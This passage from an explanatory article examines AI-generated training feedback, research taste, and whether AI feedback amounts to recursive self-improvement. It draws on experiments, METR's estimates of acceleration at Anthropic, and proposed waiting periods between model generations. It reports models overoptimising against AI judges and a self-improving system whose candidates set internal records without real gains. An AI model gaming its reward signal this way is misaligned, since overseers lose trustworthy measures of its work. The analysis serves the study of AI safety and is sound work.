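| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, where 8 meant that a student could mostly follow the plan with some further help. The experts also considered 84% of the automatically written criteria at least necessary for a good plan. The figures in the last two rows of the table were low, and the training record suggests why. The frozen marker rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger judge, rated them as increasingly wasteful. After about 120 steps, the marker's overall scores kept rising but Claude's no longer rose with them. This is the same overoptimisation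 that affects other AI judges. The team used the version from step 100.

That safeguard required a stronger judge, which Goel and colleagues acknowledge won't exist for a frontier model. Stronger judges are also only rough substitutes for experts. Cohen's kappa between the majority verdict of three frontier models and that of the experts was 0.297, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the judges and the experts had each chosen each model's plan half the time, this kappa would correspond to agreement on about 65% of pairs.

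In smaller experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, training raised the share of criteria that the model's plans met, as graded by Claude, from 12.0% to 29.7%. Training without the criteria specific to each problem raised it to only 20.9%, and training without the general guidelines to only 19.8%. Training the model to imitate model-written summaries of the papers' own solutions lowered the share to 3.4%, because the model copied the summaries' style and stopped meeting even explicit requirements.

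Training on medical papers improved plans for machine learning by 15% and for recent preprints in other subjects by 17.5%, according to the three AI judges. The preprints appeared after the models' release, so the original model could not have memorised them. But the criteria deliberately exclude results that nobody could have predicted, so a plan scores well for being sensible rather than for guessing correctly about nature. Goel and colleagues think the training mostly drew out planning ability the model already had, and they left judgments of novelty and value to people.

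### Research taste and open-ended work

Choosing which problems are worth a plan is part of what researchers call taste. *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) cites a benchmark that tries to measure taste in AI research. A model designs experiments to find, for example, the best way to fine-tune another model. If it chooses experiments better, it reaches the same performance with less computing. Progress on the benchmark sped up around the start of 2026. The benchmark is a test, but its score could also serve as a training reward because it comes from the outcome of experiments. In biology, each such score would require laboratory time. The benchmark also sets the model's goal, so it measures skill at choosing experiments more than skill at choosing problems.

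Todd, a writer on AI and careers, argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so current training methods should still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer. Models also carry over some of what they learn from checkable work. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on the harder tasks, though he accepts that research taste may be improving more slowly than average. More efficient learning algorithms could shorten the delay, and he thinks finding them is probably a checkable task itself.

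Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see "a growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but point out that most tests of automated AI research use tasks where success is easy to check. In their own open-ended test, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by frontier agents. The evaluation group METR got similar results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

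These positions are more compatible than they sound. Suppose the length of checkable tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, as METR earlier estimated for its test suite, and the length of open-ended tasks doubles every eight months. After two years, models could complete checkable tasks 64 times as long and open-ended tasks eight times as long. The gap would have widened, as Kapoor and colleagues say, but open-ended work would still have improved rapidly, as Todd says. Todd extrapolates that models will match experts on a test of scoring conceptual arguments in the first half of 2028, which is consistent with METR finding them behind in 2026.

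The disagreement is about how well skills transfer and how much delay matters. In the experimental sciences, delay is a serious problem for Todd's argument, because training needs many rounds of feedback and "longer" could mean decades. Transfer would avoid this problem, and the gains that carried over from medical papers to other subjects are mildly encouraging. But judges measured those gains by reading plans, and nobody carried out the experiments. Rejected papers from one generation of agents are also weak evidence about the next, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test as models improve.

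These studies clearly show that AI feedback in experimental science exceeds human supervision in the first of the four senses, since predictors and rubric markers give far more feedback than experts could, at much lower cost. They don't show that AI judges assess hypotheses more accurately than typical scientists, let alone the best ones. In some narrow prediction tasks, the student surpasses every human, which is the fourth sense. AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its sequence far better than any person could, but it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining.

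## Whether this amounts to recursive self-improvement

If a model trained on AI feedback is better than its predecessor at grading answers, writing problems or finding training methods, it could help train a still better model, and the process could repeat. This is the basic idea behind recursive self-improvement. Researchers disagree about whether AI feedback already qualifies, partly because they define the term differently.

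### What the term covers

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician Irving John Good. In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, pictured a "seed AI" that rewrites itself and then uses its greater intelligence to rewrite itself again.

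Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean a system designing and developing its own successor without human help. The system doesn't have to alter itself. A forum discussion, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls this the "easy" version. In the "hard" version, a model changes its own architecture while keeping all its memories and goals, which may be impossible with neural networks.

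Other writers count much smaller contributions. *Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023), from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, collects 39 cases and mentions AI feedback replacing human feedback alongside AI-designed computer circuits. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes two kinds of improvement within this broad group. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, it also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement. By that standard, a model that learns from a proof checker is doing bounded self-refinement, however good it becomes.

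### Three tests for a training loop

Good's argument requires each machine to be better at design than the last, and this has to help with the next step. Anthropic's definition adds that people are no longer needed. For AI feedback, these conditions become three questions:

1. Does the source of the training signal improve along with the model?
2. Does the better signal make the next gain larger than it would otherwise have been?
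3. Can the loop keep running without people?

| System | Does the source improve? | Does that increase the next gain? | Can it run without people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes, a better network makes the search better | Yes, though progress eventually slows | Yes, once people have written the rules and the learning algorithm |
| Constitutional AI | No, the feedback model stays fixed during training | No | Only in part, since people wrote the principles and rated helpfulness |
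| Self-rewarding models | Yes, slightly | Probably a little | For a few rounds, after people supply examples and grading instructions |
| Automated researchers | No, the agents' model stayed the same | Nobody tested this | Yes, within a task that people chose and scored |

AlphaZero does best on the three questions, but playing board games better doesn't help anyone design a learning algorithm, so it isn't what Good had in mind. We also need to ask whether the skill being improved is useful for building AI.

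Constitutional AI comes closer on that point, because judging answers is part of building a chatbot. A developer could also use each new model as the judge for the next one, so that the judge would improve between generations. People would still decide whether the new judge was better and when to switch to it.

In the meta-rewarding experiment, training both the judge and the student brought somewhat more progress than training the student alone, which is some evidence that a better judge leads to larger later gains. However, the judge's improvement didn't last.

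The automated researchers worked on the broadest task, finding better training methods, but their findings were not used to train the model that ran them. Chen, Wang and Qu describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that did more of the work by running all of a 30-billion-parameter model's post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. For several weeks, it proposed changes to the data and methods, launched training runs, read the results and decided what to keep, without human involvement. After four rounds, the model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000.

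Partway through, candidates were setting records on the system's internal measure without improving on the outside one. The system then treated a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. This is unusual, because automated systems usually don't detect their own overoptimisation. This system still needed the outside measure to detect the problem, and people had chosen its goal and the range of changes it could try.

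### When gains run out and when they don't

A loop can pass all three tests and still stop improving. Suppose the first round improves a model by 10 points on some scale, and each later round gains ρ times as much as the one before. After n rounds, the total gain is

10 · (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρⁿ⁻¹)

If ρ is below 1, the total approaches 10 / (1 − ρ) and never exceeds it. With ρ = 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total approaches 20.

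| ρ | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 65 | 88 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 | None |
| 1.1 | 61 | 159 | 573 | None |

The rows for 0.9 and 1.1 look fairly similar after five rounds, so early results are weak evidence of where a loop will end up. A real loop's ρ could also change, exceeding 1 while easy improvements remain and falling below 1 afterwards. In that case, growth would accelerate and then stop.

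In practice, people and new computer chips also contribute to every round. Suppose they add 10 points each time, plus ρ times the previous gain. With ρ = 0.5, the first four gains are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and later gains approach 20. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI's contribution, but it gets no faster. AI can therefore greatly speed up AI research without causing an intelligence explosion.

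Gains per year can also rise because rounds get shorter, even if each round gains no more than the last. If every round gained 10 points but took half as long as the one before, starting from one year, any number of rounds would fit into two years. Training runs and experiments take time, so the halving would eventually stop.

### What is known about ρ

Within a single self-grading loop, ρ is evidently below 1. Gains shrank to almost nothing within a few rounds in several experiments, and in the equations Sun and colleagues fitted to such training, each period's gain is a fixed fraction of the previous one's. Results from the self-rewarding models fit this pattern too. Their win rate rose by 5.5 points in the first self-graded round and 5.0 in the second, a ratio of 0.91. Their judges' agreement with people rose by 1.7 points and then 1.3, a ratio of 0.76. Two rounds are far too few for a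 good estimate, and longer answers probably inflated the win rates.

These ratios also depend on the scale. In the earlier example of a model filtering its own answers, accuracy rose by less in each round, but each round multiplied the odds of a right answer by the same factor, so ρ was exactly 1 on a log-odds scale. Gains on any test with a maximum score will eventually shrink, even if the underlying ability keeps growing.

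For AI research as a whole, the main uncertainty is whether more AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. If they can, a company could speed up its research with the chips it already has; otherwise, thousands of extra agents will mostly wait for experiments to finish. Chen, Wang and Qu report that the economists Whitfill and Wu studied this question using data on four leading AI developers from 2014 to 2024. They found that computing power and researchers can replace each other in one version of their model, but not in another that accounts for the size of the largest training runs. The best available data therefore don't settle whether ρ is above or below 1.

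*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites a review of AI improving AI, which concluded that evidence for lasting, compounding gains is still limited. Few experiments could have produced such evidence, because that takes several generations of models, each helping to build the next.

### The case for calling it an early form

A strict definition of recursive self-improvement applies only once an AI system can build its successor alone, and by then it may be too late to prepare. One commenter in the forum discussion instead treats recursive self-improvement as a continuum, giving the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which writes most of the code that improves it. The loop is incomplete, but Claude is speeding up its own development. The commenter then asks how far removed people would have to be for this to count fully, and the continuum has no obvious threshold.

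There is a good case for including AI feedback on Woodside's list. A model's judgments change the parameters of the next model, which can then judge better, and each step replaces work that people used to do. The list also shows that by 2023 many separate parts of AI development had begun to use AI, including writing prompts, generating training data and designing networks, and small gains in each could add up to a large one.

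But this definition is too broad to predict much. It includes both a self-grading loop that stalls after two rounds and one that never stalls. It doesn't specify how large ρ is, which is the question that makes people worry about recursive self-improvement.

### The case against

Salvaggio, writing in November 2026, thinks there is a simpler explanation for the recent acceleration. Scores rose because developers trained models on tasks with automatically checkable answers, including coding, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. He argues that these gains don't show that models have improved at whatever else they would need to drive their own progress.

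He also asks what the "self" is in self-improvement. A model can't produce equally good signals about every part of its own design, so an outside source has to supply them. Without one, he expects agents with the same training to repeat and amplify the same ideas, like the feedback from a microphone placed too close to its loudspeaker.

His best evidence is an experiment from summer 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to design and run experiments to answer them, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents could build the software, but they made poor use of feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a test called SoundnessBench that showed a related weakness in judging research. Given 1,099 research proposals that human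 reviewers had already scored, 12 leading models consistently rated them too favourably.

These results are good evidence against Anthropic's full version of recursive self-improvement, at least for the models tested, but weaker evidence against rapid acceleration. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this kind of work well. If so, models with poor judgment could still speed up research greatly while people choose the direction. The microphone comparison also applies best to a closed loop, and developers have no reason to run one when they can add tests, experiments and human checks.

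### Gains follow the grounding

Chen, Wang and Qu propose a middle position. They rank training signals by reliability and find that systems improve most where the signal is most reliable.

| Signal, from most to least reliable | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifiers | A proof checker | Work only on formal statements |
| Execution feedback | Running code on tests | Wrong programs can pass |
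| Learned judges | Reward models and AI judges | Know only so much, and the student can exploit them |
| Intrinsic signals | A model's confidence or majority vote | Easiest of all to game |

This table ranks reliability, whereas Yang and colleagues' levels rank human effort. Even the second row is less reliable than it looks. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark.

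The survey includes the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, as the models increasingly reworded what they had already written. Grounding the models with a single verification step in the third round made the amount rise again. The models were not trained on their revisions, so the study bears only indirectly on training loops.

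Grounding doesn't guarantee progress either. The survey also covers a study of training on code with a correct, automatic pass-or-fail reward. Single-attempt accuracy rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes nearly to zero.

Chen, Wang and Qu call their finding a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". Another reason for caution is that improvement is easier to demonstrate where answers are easy to check, so weak results in open-ended work may partly reflect weak measurement. Researchers also choose checkable tasks more often. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) found that 31 of 45 self-improving systems used a target that a machine could check. The survey's sample favours recent papers, with 74% from 2026.

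Still, the pattern is consistent with the experiments on self-grading, judges and proof checkers, and it suggests what could keep ρ from falling. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that completely closed loops degrade, that practical systems needn't be completely closed, and that nobody knows how much outside evidence is enough. They also point out that the ranking doesn't evaluate the goal itself. A system with a perfect checker could therefore keep making progress on a question that is no longer worth answering.

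### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic's June 2026 account is the fullest public evidence from inside an AI company. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it doesn't measure the code's value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and the company thinks this is also somewhat high. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code of the same quality implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's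 output, though others at METR disagree.

Anthropic also asks every new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. The task has a fixed goal and an automatic check, so it is near the top of the survey's ranking.

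The evidence on research judgment is more limited. Anthropic found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the best model's suggestion higher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test put the researchers at a disadvantage because it included only moments when they had chosen badly. The judge also came from the same model family as the models being tested. The improvement over time is more informative than the 64%, though a newer model might also have learned to write suggestions that a Claude judge rates highly.

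People still chose which problems to work on, as they did in the April automated-researcher project, which Anthropic presents as a first demonstration of open-ended research by Claude.

### METR's assessment

In November 2026, METR published a more independent estimate. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's staff took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

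METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Measurement | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
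| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI.

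Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The report is therefore stronger evidence than a company's own claim but weaker than a study others can reproduce.

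Both accounts measure AI research as a whole, in which models also write code, run experiments, fix failed training runs and analyse data, so neither isolates the effect of AI feedback. Better AI judges and training problems that models write for themselves might explain much of the acceleration or hardly any of it.

A faster pace isn't enough to determine ρ either. In the model with steady outside effort, a rate of 1.2 without AI and 2 with it would correspond to ρ = 0.4, if the rounds are equally long and the pace has settled. If the pace is still climbing, ρ could be much higher. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no strongly diminishing returns. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that if the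 acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That condition assumes that ρ will stay high, which a single doubling can't establish.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, also thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. That threshold applies when progress is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

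### A wait between generations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, outlines legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Under his proposal, a company that has trained a new frontier model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it in its own AI research. He opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

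As an experiment, Anthropic has committed to a 14-day period in which it will not apply a model that advances the frontier to research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. Read literally, this would rule out using the new model to grade answers or write problems for its successor.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In its forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In the simple model above, a wait makes each round longer but leaves ρ unchanged. It gives people more time to test each AI model, but if ρ is at or above 1, the gains still have no limit.

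In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day commitment inadequate. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of the loop from dangerous capabilities, as he supposes, the waits would total at most 84 days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) considers the proposal a step in the right direction, but he would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years.
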